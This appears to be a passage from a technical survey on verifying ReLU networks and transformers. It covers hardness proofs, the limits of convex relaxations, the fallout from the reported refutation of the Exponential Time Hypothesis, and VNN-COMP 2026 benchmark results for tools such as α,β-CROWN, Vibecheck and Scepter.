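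A contract has to record the facts that the next module needs. In the earlier example, separate intervals for a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2 doubled the range of (a + b)/2, and a contract that guarantees only those intervals would do the same. A contract that guarantees |a| + |b| ≤ 2 gives the exact range, [−1, 1]. In the two-neuron network, the guarantee h1 + h2 ≤ 2 is ideal for bounding y, but it gives no lower bound on h1 or h2.

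The tent map T shows how contracts behave over many steps. The earlier proof that its output stays between 0 and 1 is a chain of identical contracts, and it loses no precision however long the chain is.

A contract about accuracy, by contrast, gets weaker with each copy. Suppose a summary of T also keeps values between 0 and 1 and is never wrong by more than e. The slope of T is 2 or −2, so each copy can double the error it receives and add another e. After k copies the error can be as large as (2ᵏ − 1)·e, which is 1,023e for ten copies. Even if e is only 0.001, this bound is 1.023, which is larger than the whole output range, so the contract no longer provides any information.

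Errors in early layers are the most harmful in such a chain, because every later layer can amplify them. The refinement experiments of Chau and colleagues fit this pattern. When their tool tried each deleted neuron in turn and restored the one that helped most, most of the neurons it restored were in the first layer.

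## Theorems on how the cost grows

One pass of bound propagation takes polynomial time, but a complete answer may need a separate case for every combination of unstable neurons. Complexity theorems address whether any possible algorithm could avoid that growth in running time. Most of them depend on an assumption that researchers believe but have not proved, such as P ≠ NP.

### A network built from a logical formula

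A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The usual way to prove hardness is to translate a known hard problem into the new one. For ReLU networks, a convenient choice is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a formula, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C".

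Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, translates each clause into four ReLUs. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. If the input for A is x, then "A" has the value x and "not A" has the value 1 − x. A clause whose three terms have the values a, b and c adds this to the output:

(2/3)·(ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(b − 1/2) + ReLU(c − 1/2)) − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − 1/3).

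The first three ReLUs count the true terms, and the fourth cancels the excess if there is more than one.

| True terms in the clause | First three ReLUs, weighted | Fourth ReLU | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

For example, the formula "(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or not C)" gives a network with eight ReLUs. If only A is true, both clauses hold and the output is 2/3. If all three are true, the second clause fails and the output is 1/3.

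A verifier also has to consider inputs between 0 and 1, which have no logical meaning. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 cannot lower the output, so some input made up only of 0s and 1s always reaches the highest output. For example, the output is about 0.27 at (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) and 2/3 at the rounded point (1, 0, 0).

The proof compares a loss with a gain. Each term in the formula loses a third of its input's distance from the nearer whole value. A clause that is false after rounding can gain at most a third of the distances of its own three terms, and a clause that is true after rounding cannot exceed 1/3. The gains come from only some of the terms and the losses from all of them, so the total cannot rise. For a formula with m clauses, the network's maximum is therefore exactly

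(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

Any assignment makes exactly one of the eight clauses that contain A, B and C with every combination of "not" false, so the network's maximum output is 7/3. Replacing the clause "A or B or C" with a copy of another clause makes the formula satisfiable, by setting all three variables to false, and raises the maximum to 8/3. The property "the output is at most 2.5" therefore holds for the first network and fails for the second. A fast verifier that always answered such questions correctly could be used to solve 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, quickly.

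These networks have one hidden layer, each neuron takes at most three inputs, and no weight is larger than 1, so hardness does not require depth or extreme weights. It does not require the logic of clauses either. Soltanalian also describes a network that sums ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi) over every edge of a graph. Its maximum is the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when the nodes are split into two groups, which is also NP-hard to compute.

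### Noise in the weights

Unlike a trained network, the clause network has neatly aligned weights. If the hardness depended on this alignment, a little noise in the weights might remove the hardness. Noise has a similar effect on the simplex method for linear programming, which can take exponential time on specially designed problems but takes polynomial time on average after a small random change to their numbers.

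Soltanalian shows that small random changes to a network are also unlikely to make exact verification tractable. In the theorem, an adversary chooses a network, and then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048, followed by rounding. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial average running time on the noisy version of every such network, NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most complexity theorists believe that NP is not contained in BPP.

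The proof needs a gap between the two cases that is too large for the noise to hide. Håstad showed in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied. The network's maximum is m/3 for satisfiable formulas and at most 3m/10 for the others. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side.

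The noise affects up to 14m + 4 numbers, so its total effect also grows with m, but that total is at most about 0.009m on average. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is less than one in 2,900 for 64 clauses. A randomised algorithm could therefore solve the original problem by building the network, adding the noise and running the hypothetical fast verifier with a time limit.

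Simulations illustrate why the gap must grow with the network. Soltanalian built larger networks from independent copies of the eight-clause examples. With noise of 0.042, one copy kept its correct answer about 70 per cent of the time, and 128 copies together did so 99 per cent of the time. In another test, where only one copy contained the fault, the noise level at which the proof's guarantee still held half the time fell from about 0.001 for one copy to less than 0.00001 for 128.

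### How many linear regions there can be

An exact method can also list the linear regions, and its cost then depends on how many there are. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse a simple algorithm that does this one layer at a time. On a region where all earlier layers are linear, each neuron in the next layer switches along a flat boundary. With d inputs, n such boundaries divide the region into at most

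1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i boundaries out of n. For fixed d, this grows as n^d. Every layer can multiply the count again, so a network with L hidden layers has on the order of n^(Ld) regions at most. Froese and colleagues write the exponent as (ℓ − 1)d because they include the output layer in ℓ.

The table gives the resulting limits for hidden layers of 100 neurons.

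| Inputs | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 | 7.9 × 10⁷ | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10³⁹ |
| 784 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ |

When a layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, as in the last row, the formula gives 2ⁿ pieces, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons.

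The algorithm solves one linear program per region, each in polynomial time. Its total running time is n^(Ld) times a polynomial in N, the length of the network's description. If d and L are fixed, this is polynomial in the size of the network, but the exponent is already very high with ten inputs.

Real counts can be far lower than the formula allows. For an ACAS Xu network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the formula allows about 2 × 10³⁸ regions, but Yarbrough and colleagues found 39,835.

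*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) offers a partial explanation. It proves that, for networks with random weights, the average number of patterns in a box of fixed size is at most of order T^d/d!, up to a constant raised to the power d, where T is the total number of neurons and d is the input dimension. Depth no longer appears in the exponent. With T = 300, d = 5 and the constant set to 1, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁰. In the paper's experiments, the counts stayed fairly close to this scale during training. The theorem does not rule out specially chosen weights, such as those that give the tent map exponentially many pieces, and it does not help with images, where d is in the hundreds.

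### Hardness with few inputs

The clause network needs an input for every variable, so it leaves open whether networks with few inputs are easy to verify. Many controllers have fewer than ten inputs. Researchers in parameterized complexity study such questions by separating one quantity, here the number of inputs d, from the overall size of the problem.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(d)·N^c, where f may grow extremely fast but c does not depend on d. Enumerating regions does not meet this definition, because its running time has d in the exponent of n. The difference matters even for small d. With 1,000 neurons in one hidden layer and ten inputs, n^d is 10³⁰, whereas a fixed-parameter bound such as 2^d·n² is about a billion.

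W-hardness is evidence that a problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm. The standard example of a W[1]-hard problem is Clique, which asks whether a graph contains k nodes that are all connected to one another. Trying every group of k nodes in a graph of n nodes takes time of order n^k. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would also give one for Clique. W[1] is the first in a series of levels. Each level contains the one before it, and researchers generally believe it is strictly larger.

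Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the input dimension d. They reduce from a version of Clique in which the nodes have k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and the input's value selects a node of that colour.

To detect whether two selected nodes are connected, the network must identify the pair. Froese and colleagues number the nodes so that all sums of two numbers are different, as they are for 1, 2, 4 and 8. The sum of two inputs then identifies a pair of nodes, so ReLUs that take only this sum as input can respond to the pairs that have an edge. With k colours, the network's maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the required clique exists and at least 1 lower if it does not. For three colours, the maximum is 6 if the clique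 exists and at most 5 otherwise.

This construction has exactly k inputs, however large the graph is. A fixed-parameter algorithm for the network would therefore also find cliques.

With L hidden layers, the problem is hard for level L of the hierarchy, so adding layers makes it harder in this formal sense. If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input. Approximating the maximum within any fixed factor is also hard, because any such approximation must distinguish a positive maximum from zero.

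Some questions about networks with few inputs are easier. For one hidden layer, an algorithm can determine whether two different inputs ever give the same list of outputs, and its running time is at most (d + 1)^d times a polynomial in n. For input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input, Froese and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for one measure of how quickly the output can change.

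### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

W-hardness alone does not determine the best possible exponent. It rules out a running time of f(d)·N^c, but an n^√d method could still exist. For 100 neurons and 25 inputs, that method would take 10¹⁰ steps instead of 10⁵⁰. In their September 2026 version, Froese and colleagues described enumeration as essentially optimal, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that the time to solve 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some c > 0, where n is here the number of variables.

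In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose core was found by an internal Claude model without human input, and the result has a computer-checked proof. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the exponent of the new algorithms as n·log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor, which is smaller than any fixed fraction of n for large enough n.

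The optimality claim has therefore lost its support, because the first of the two steps in its argument no longer holds. In that step, the hypothesis implied that no algorithm finds cliques in time f(k)·n^o(k), where o(k) grows more slowly than k. The second step used the network construction to transfer this limit from k to d. The construction does not depend on the hypothesis, so the proofs of NP-hardness and W-hardness are unaffected.

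In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow points out that the consequences of the Exponential Time Hypothesis may still be true even though the hypothesis is false. Some of them, however, are false. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (Firbas and Sorge, 2026) uses the new 3-SAT algorithms to solve a graph problem faster than the hypothesis had allowed.

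Researchers have already proposed replacements. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) discusses one by Szeider, which is about finding a clique in a graph whose nodes form a k by k grid. The clique must contain one node from each row, and trying every choice takes k^k steps. Szeider hypothesizes that no algorithm has a substantially smaller exponent, and Molter notes that the new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to yield such an algorithm in general.

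This hypothesis also implies that Clique has no f(k)·n^o(k) algorithm. Making k coloured copies of a graph turns Clique into the coloured version without changing k, so the construction of Froese and colleagues would again show that the exponent for one hidden layer must grow in proportion to d. The claim that enumeration is optimal can therefore rest on this newer and less tested assumption.

Brunner and colleagues prefer the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. It rules out a running time of 2^(s^0.99) for formulas of length s but allows 2^(s/log s), whereas the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have ruled out both. The clause network grows in proportion to its formula, so the Satisfiability Hypothesis implies the same limit for exact verification, with s as the number of neurons.

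The new algorithms do not speed up verification in practice. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), the proved running time beats older methods for general 3-SAT only with at least about 2^(10⁹) variables. Fortnow adds that the algorithms give nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum, because translating those problems into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Ordinary ReLU networks have the same problem, because a layer of n neurons can have n² weights, and translating the arithmetic directly into clauses adds variables for every multiplication.

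### What convex relaxations cannot prove

Bound propagation takes polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP, its bounds must sometimes be loose. Håstad's result gives a minimum size for the error. Suppose a polynomial-time method always produced an upper bound less than 10/9 of the true maximum. The bound would be below m/3 for a formula in which every assignment fails a tenth of the clauses, and at least m/3 for a satisfiable formula. The method would therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula, which is NP-hard.

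The common relaxations do worse on the clause network. The tightest convex shape around a single ReLU's graph is a triangle, with the straight upper line from bound propagation as one side and the ReLU's own two pieces as the others. Set every input to 1/2. Each of the first three ReLUs in a clause really outputs 0, but the triangle allows 1/4. The clause can then add

(2/3)·(3/4) − 1/6 = 1/3,

exactly as if it were satisfied. The upper bound is therefore m/3 for every formula, satisfiable or not. For both of the eight-clause networks it is 8/3, although one of them never exceeds 7/3. Splitting the input for A at 1/2 leaves this bound unchanged. Splitting the input for B as well gives four cases, and in each of them the bound falls to the true value, 7/3.

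Salman and colleagues named this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They showed that many existing verifiers compute bounds within one family of relaxations. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best relaxation in that family exactly, but the results were not much better than those of the faster tools. For the network with h1 and h2, the barrier is 3, the same bound obtained earlier by substituting lines back to the input.

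A relaxation that describes both neurons together can include the condition h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which gives the exact maximum. But joint descriptions lose information when a tool passes them from layer to layer. For example, suppose x ranges from −1 to 1, the first layer computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the second outputs the smaller of the two, a − ReLU(a − b). Either a or b is always zero, so the output is always zero. The possible pairs (a, b) include (1, 0) and (0, 1), and any convex set that contains both also contains (1/2, 1/2), so even the best convex description of the first layer allows the second to output 1/2.

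In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao and colleagues prove that a relaxation that treats any fixed number of neurons and layers jointly, even perfectly, is still incomplete for some networks. They also show how to restore completeness, either by dividing the input set into convex parts, as branch and bound does, or by adding a polynomial number of specially designed ReLUs to the network without changing the function it computes.

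The second remedy is possible because the same function can be easy or hard to bound depending on how a network computes it. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader and colleagues (2024) asked which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. For functions of one variable, more precise relaxations make this possible for more functions. With two or more inputs, relaxing each neuron separately cannot give exact bounds on every input range, whatever the network, even for simple functions such as the larger of two numbers, the function in Hjort and Rezine's example.

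### Transformers and circuits

Transformers are at least as hard to analyse as feed-forward networks. If all attention heads output zero and normalisation is left out, a transformer with ReLUs applies an ordinary network to each token, and that network can be the clause network. Variable input length makes the problem harder still. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2025) shows that for idealised transformers with exact arithmetic, no algorithm can always decide whether a transformer accepts at least one input sequence. With fixed-width numbers, as on a real computer, the problem is decidable in the cases studied, but some versions still require more than exponential time in the worst case unless widely held assumptions fail.

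Finding the smallest circuit that matches a network on all inputs is hard for a related reason. If we subtract m/3 − 1/6 from the clause network's output and pass the result through one more ReLU, the final output is zero for every input exactly when the formula has no solution. In that case, an empty circuit, which always outputs zero, matches the network on every input. A program that could find the smallest matching circuit would therefore also solve 3-SAT. This hardness result applies to the guarantees that Hadad and colleagues obtain with a verifier, although their input regions are usually small.

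*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies many versions of the circuit discovery problem for fully connected networks. Many remain intractable even when features of the network or circuit are small, or when an approximate answer is enough. Some more modest questions about circuits are tractable. For example, a researcher who accepts a circuit that is not the smallest possible avoids one source of difficulty but still has to check that the circuit works.

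### Trained networks

All these hardness proofs use specially constructed networks, not networks trained on data. Soltanalian lists conditions under which the noise theorem does not rule out fast algorithms: monotone networks, a fixed number of inputs, few unstable neurons, special architectures, and wide margins from training.

If all weights are non-negative, raising an input never lowers the output, so running the network once at the upper corner of an input box gives the maximum output over that box. If only k neurons are unstable, a verifier can solve one linear program for each of at most 2ᵏ cases, which is practical for small k regardless of how many other neurons the network has.

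The number of unstable neurons depends on the property being verified as well as the network. In the digit classifier tested with symbolic propagation, the smallest brightness change left 24 neurons unstable, which gives at most 17 million cases. The largest left 950, which raises the limit to a 286-digit number, although a good verifier may rule out most of those cases in large groups.

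## Benchmark measurements of the size that can be handled

The complexity theorems concern worst cases, so only experiments can show how large a trained network a verifier can handle. The most systematic experiments come from VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 round, in which thirteen tools competed on 3,373 problems about 467 networks in the regular track. An extended track added 245 problems that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include.

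### The 2026 competition

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks use the ONNX file format and the properties use the VNN-LIB language, so every tool reads the same files. The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines. Teams choose among three machines that cost the same: one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and two with fewer processors and one graphics card each. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on the machine with the newer card, which has 24 GB of memory.

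A benchmark is a group of related problems. Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets the time limit for each problem. These limits should add up to at most six hours, so most problems get between a few seconds and a few minutes. Fast answers earn no bonus. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points. The regular track has 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

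| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of the problems and had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Because every benchmark counts equally, the value of a single problem varies a lot. α,β-CROWN solved 14 more problems than Vibecheck on a traffic-sign benchmark with 45 problems, which was worth 39 points, more than half of its overall lead. On the largest benchmark, 14 problems would have been worth about one point.

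SuperSimple, in the last row, is a deliberately basic tool that came ninth. It searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each, and never splits a problem into cases. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. The number of problems solved is therefore a poor measure of proving power unless proofs are counted separately.

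The top tools all add case splitting. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in 2025, the best performers combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation on a graphics processor, which can bound thousands of cases at once. α,β-CROWN also adds inequalities that rule out combinations of neuron states, and it passes some small networks to an integer-programming solver.

Vibecheck, the runner-up, is an AI-written program. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including zonotopes, integer programming and slope optimisation, with a fast branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". It solved over 400 more problems than the third-placed tool and received no penalties for wrong answers. The same group's older verifier, nnenum,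 came eleventh.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes nearly the same rules and the same three machines, but the two years' total scores are not comparable. The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025, and each score is relative to the best tool of its own year. Placings are slightly more informative. α,β-CROWN won both times. NeuralSAT's listed code version was the same in both years, but it fell from second place to fourth. Vibecheck, which finished ahead of it, was new, and PyRAT had moved from the machine without a graphics card to one with a card. NeuralSAT also lost all its points on two benchmarks because of penalties.

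### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and their properties have stayed the same since 2017, so results on them can be compared over a longer period. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. In the original experiments, a problem took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2019, Elboher and colleagues still allowed 20 hours per problem.

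The time limit in 2026 was 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. Four other tools missed seven or fewer. PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on each of the first 42 problems, excluding start-up time.

Faster hardware explains only part of this. nnenum solved 183 problems without a graphics card. SuperSimple, also without one, solved 92, so a single pass of modern bound propagation and a search for counterexamples are enough for about half of the problems. The rest need splitting, which works well here because the networks have only five inputs.

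Developers have also had nine years to improve their tools on these networks, so the results may overstate how well the tools work on other networks. A new benchmark in the extended track has 50 different problems about ACAS Xu networks, written in a version of VNN-LIB that can express properties of several networks at once. α,β-CROWN solved all 50, PyRAT solved 40, and Vibecheck solved 38.

### Linear bounds for 13.6 million neurons

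The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that VGG-16 has 13.6 million neurons. The paper's tool, Scepter, ran the DeepPoly analysis on the whole network. None of the earlier DeepPoly implementations tested in the paper analyzed a network with more than about 968,000 neurons.

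Scepter computes the same bounds as the earlier tools but avoids repeating part of the work. DeepPoly's backward pass multiplies large matrices of coefficients, most of which are zero. If each neuron in a convolutional layer reads a window of three neighbouring values and applies the same three weights at every position, a tool can store those three weights instead of the whole matrix. When the pass reaches a ReLU, it multiplies each coefficient by the slope of the linear bound for a different neuron, so the coefficients now vary by position, although the windows still have width three. After another convolution of width three, the windows have width five.

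The network's architecture alone determines which coefficients are non-zero and which of those are shared, while the weights and the input set determine their values. Earlier tools work out both in every run, so the graphics processor often waits while the main processor decides how to store the next matrix and which operation to use. Scepter makes these decisions once for each architecture and writes out a fixed program of numerical operations, which can then run on any weights and any input set of the same shape.

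One difficulty is that DeepPoly normally stops substituting once all remaining coefficients are zero, which depends on their numerical values. Scepter follows the network's connections instead. This can add substitutions for terms whose coefficient is zero, but Singh and colleagues prove that the bounds are identical in exact arithmetic.

On the networks that both tools completed, Scepter ran DeepPoly 5.7 times faster on average than auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN uses to compute bounds. Scepter was 8.5 times faster on networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons and about twice as fast on those with 100,000 to a million, probably because numerical work takes up more of the running time in large networks. To save memory, Scepter processes independent neurons in groups and discards each group's large matrices before starting the next.

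More precise analyses still reach their limits on smaller networks. Interval propagation took 2.4 seconds on VGG-16, and auto_LiRPA could already run the same analysis in about 2.9 seconds. The largest network analyzed with zonotopes had 558,000 neurons. On that network, zonotopes took 20.7 seconds per image and intervals took 0.08 seconds.

### A finished analysis and a proved property

The figure of 13.6 million neurons means that the analysis produced bounds within 1,000 seconds and 80 GB of memory. The speed and size comparisons count such completed runs, whether or not the bounds were tight enough to prove anything. In a separate comparison, Singh and colleagues state that Scepter certified VGG-16 and ResNet50, which has 2.9 million neurons, while α,β-CROWN ran out of time on VGG-16 and out of memory on ResNet50. However, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the perturbation for VGG-16 was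 only about a fiftieth of the smallest step between two shades in an ordinary image file.

α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG-16 problems in the competition, so the same network can be within a tool's reach or beyond it. The competition's properties range from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and the tools had an average of 20 minutes for each.

Computing bounds faster can lead to more proofs when a tool splits the input set. Singh and colleagues tested this on a competition benchmark about the stability of a small drone controller. They ran the same splitting procedure with Scepter and with auto_LiRPA, allowing 25 seconds per problem. With Scepter, the procedure handled a median of 6.3 million pieces of the input set per second and solved all 80 problems within 19 seconds each. With auto_LiRPA, it solved 12. Exactly 12 of these properties were found to be false in the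 competition, so the auto_LiRPA version had found a counterexample to every false property but had proved none of the true ones.

Scepter processed only 5.4 times as many pieces per second as auto_LiRPA, so a time limit of two minutes might have closed most of the gap. The complete α,β-CROWN tool also solved all 80 competition problems with a time limit of about 25 seconds, although it relies on auto_LiRPA. On another control benchmark, Scepter solved 33 of 36 problems and auto_LiRPA solved 32, so the extra speed made almost no difference.

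### Memory and several graphics processors

Verifying a large network can use up a graphics processor's memory before it reaches the time limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tried to spread the load over two processors with methods that developers use to train large models.

The memory model counts matrices. In a network with d layers of width h, each layer's weights form a matrix of h² numbers. The backward pass also keeps C coefficient matrices of the same size in memory. With P processors, the peak memory on each is roughly as follows.

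| Method | What it divides | Numbers stored per processor | d = 4, C = 2, P = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | Nothing | (d + C)·h² | 6h² |
| Tensor parallelism | Weights and coefficients | (d + C)·h²/P | 3h² |
| Fully sharded | Weights only | (d/P + 1 + C)·h² | 5h² |

The fully sharded method needs the extra h² because it reassembles one complete weight matrix at a time. Each processor always holds at least (1 + C)·h², so adding more processors helps less and less.

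Tensor parallelism did halve the memory, from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per processor, for a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. But each processor then holds only part of a layer, and computing linear bounds for the neurons inside a divided block would require constant communication. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals there instead. The bounds remained sound but became much looser as the number of divided blocks grew. For digit classifiers with layers of 256 neurons, the largest differences from the bounds computed on one processor were:

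| Network | Divided blocks | Difference in lower bound | Difference in upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 2 | 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 256 × 4 | 2 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 256 × 6 | 3 | 792 | 750 |

The error in the first row comes only from rounding. In the other rows, interval errors multiply with depth, as in the earlier example of paired linear layers. A bound that is off by 750 is unlikely to show which class has the highest score.

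The fully sharded method produced bit-for-bit identical bounds. It reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent for networks with layers of at least 4,096 neurons. The model had predicted 12 to 20 per cent for four layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference to memory overheads that the model omits.

These savings disappeared when the verifier used branch and bound. α-CROWN stores adjustable slopes for every neuron in every case in the current batch, and these take far more space than the weights. One network for digit images had 1.5 MB of weights but needed about 1.5 GB for slopes with a batch of 4,096 cases. Dividing its weights raised peak memory by 4 MB because of communication overhead. Dividing the weights did not help a network for colour images either, which had 95 MB of weights and over 4 GB of slopes.

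An early version of the experiment seemed to show a 27-fold advantage for two processors. However, the single-processor run automatically increased its batch size, so the two runs did different amounts of work. The advantage disappeared when both runs processed the same cases.

### Why neuron counts mislead

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on nine of the 2026 benchmarks, ordered by the size of the smallest network in each.

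| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
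| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The drone benchmark has the smallest network, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true properties. PyRAT, which came third overall, proved none of them, although it solved 15 of the 18 problems on VGG-16.

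The number of inputs matters because a tool can divide the input space directly when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each input gives 32 boxes for five inputs, but a 925-digit number of boxes for 3,072 inputs. Some of the image generators are also transformers. They are up to a thousand times larger than the small vision transformers but have only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all but one of their problems. Of the 209 regular-track problems it left unsolved, 190 came from five image-classification benchmarks, each with at least 784 inputs.

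The size of the input set also matters because a larger set usually makes more neurons unstable, as in the digit classifier discussed earlier. All 18 properties of VGG-16 can be provable because changing a single pixel leaves most of the network's neurons stable.

The success rates also depend on how the proposers chose the problems. For the CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks, they left out images that plain CROWN could handle, so a tool that scored 62 per cent on the transformers would not necessarily fail on 38 per cent of ordinary images. On the transformer benchmark, ACT, which came tenth overall, received credit for proving all 200 properties. The proposers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would be hard to detect.

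### The same function with a harder proof

ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes a network harder to verify by turning some of its stable neurons into unstable ones, while keeping its outputs the same.

The two-neuron example shows how such a change can make a proof harder. Let x1 range from 1 to 2 and x2 from −1 to 1, the case in which both neurons are stable and bound propagation gives the exact maximum of 4. The first neuron receives z = x1 + x2, which lies between 0 and 3. Now replace z with

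ReLU(z − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − z) + 1.5

and pass the result to the original ReLU. This expression always equals z, so the network's output is the same for every input. But both of the new ReLUs are unstable, so the upper bound on y is now at least 4.75, whatever slopes the tool chooses. To get back to 4, the verifier has to split the problem on whether z is above or below 1.5.

The ReluSplitter benchmark adds unstable neurons to networks from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, and allows three times the original time limit for the altered versions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems, so the strongest tools can handle the extra unstable neurons in networks of up to 625,000 parameters. NeuralSAT solved 108, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52. These totals combine original and altered networks, so they do not measure how much difficulty the changes added.

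### Certified training and its price

Training can also make a network easier to verify. Certified training computes bounds on the network's scores for a small region around each training image and adjusts the weights to improve both these bounds and the predictions. This favours networks in which few neurons are unstable and simple bounds are tight.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six convolutional networks with the CNN-7 architecture this way for the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The figures are percentages of those images. "Proved" means that the network classifies the image correctly and gives the same answer for every allowed change.

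| Images | Change per pixel | Network | Correct | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
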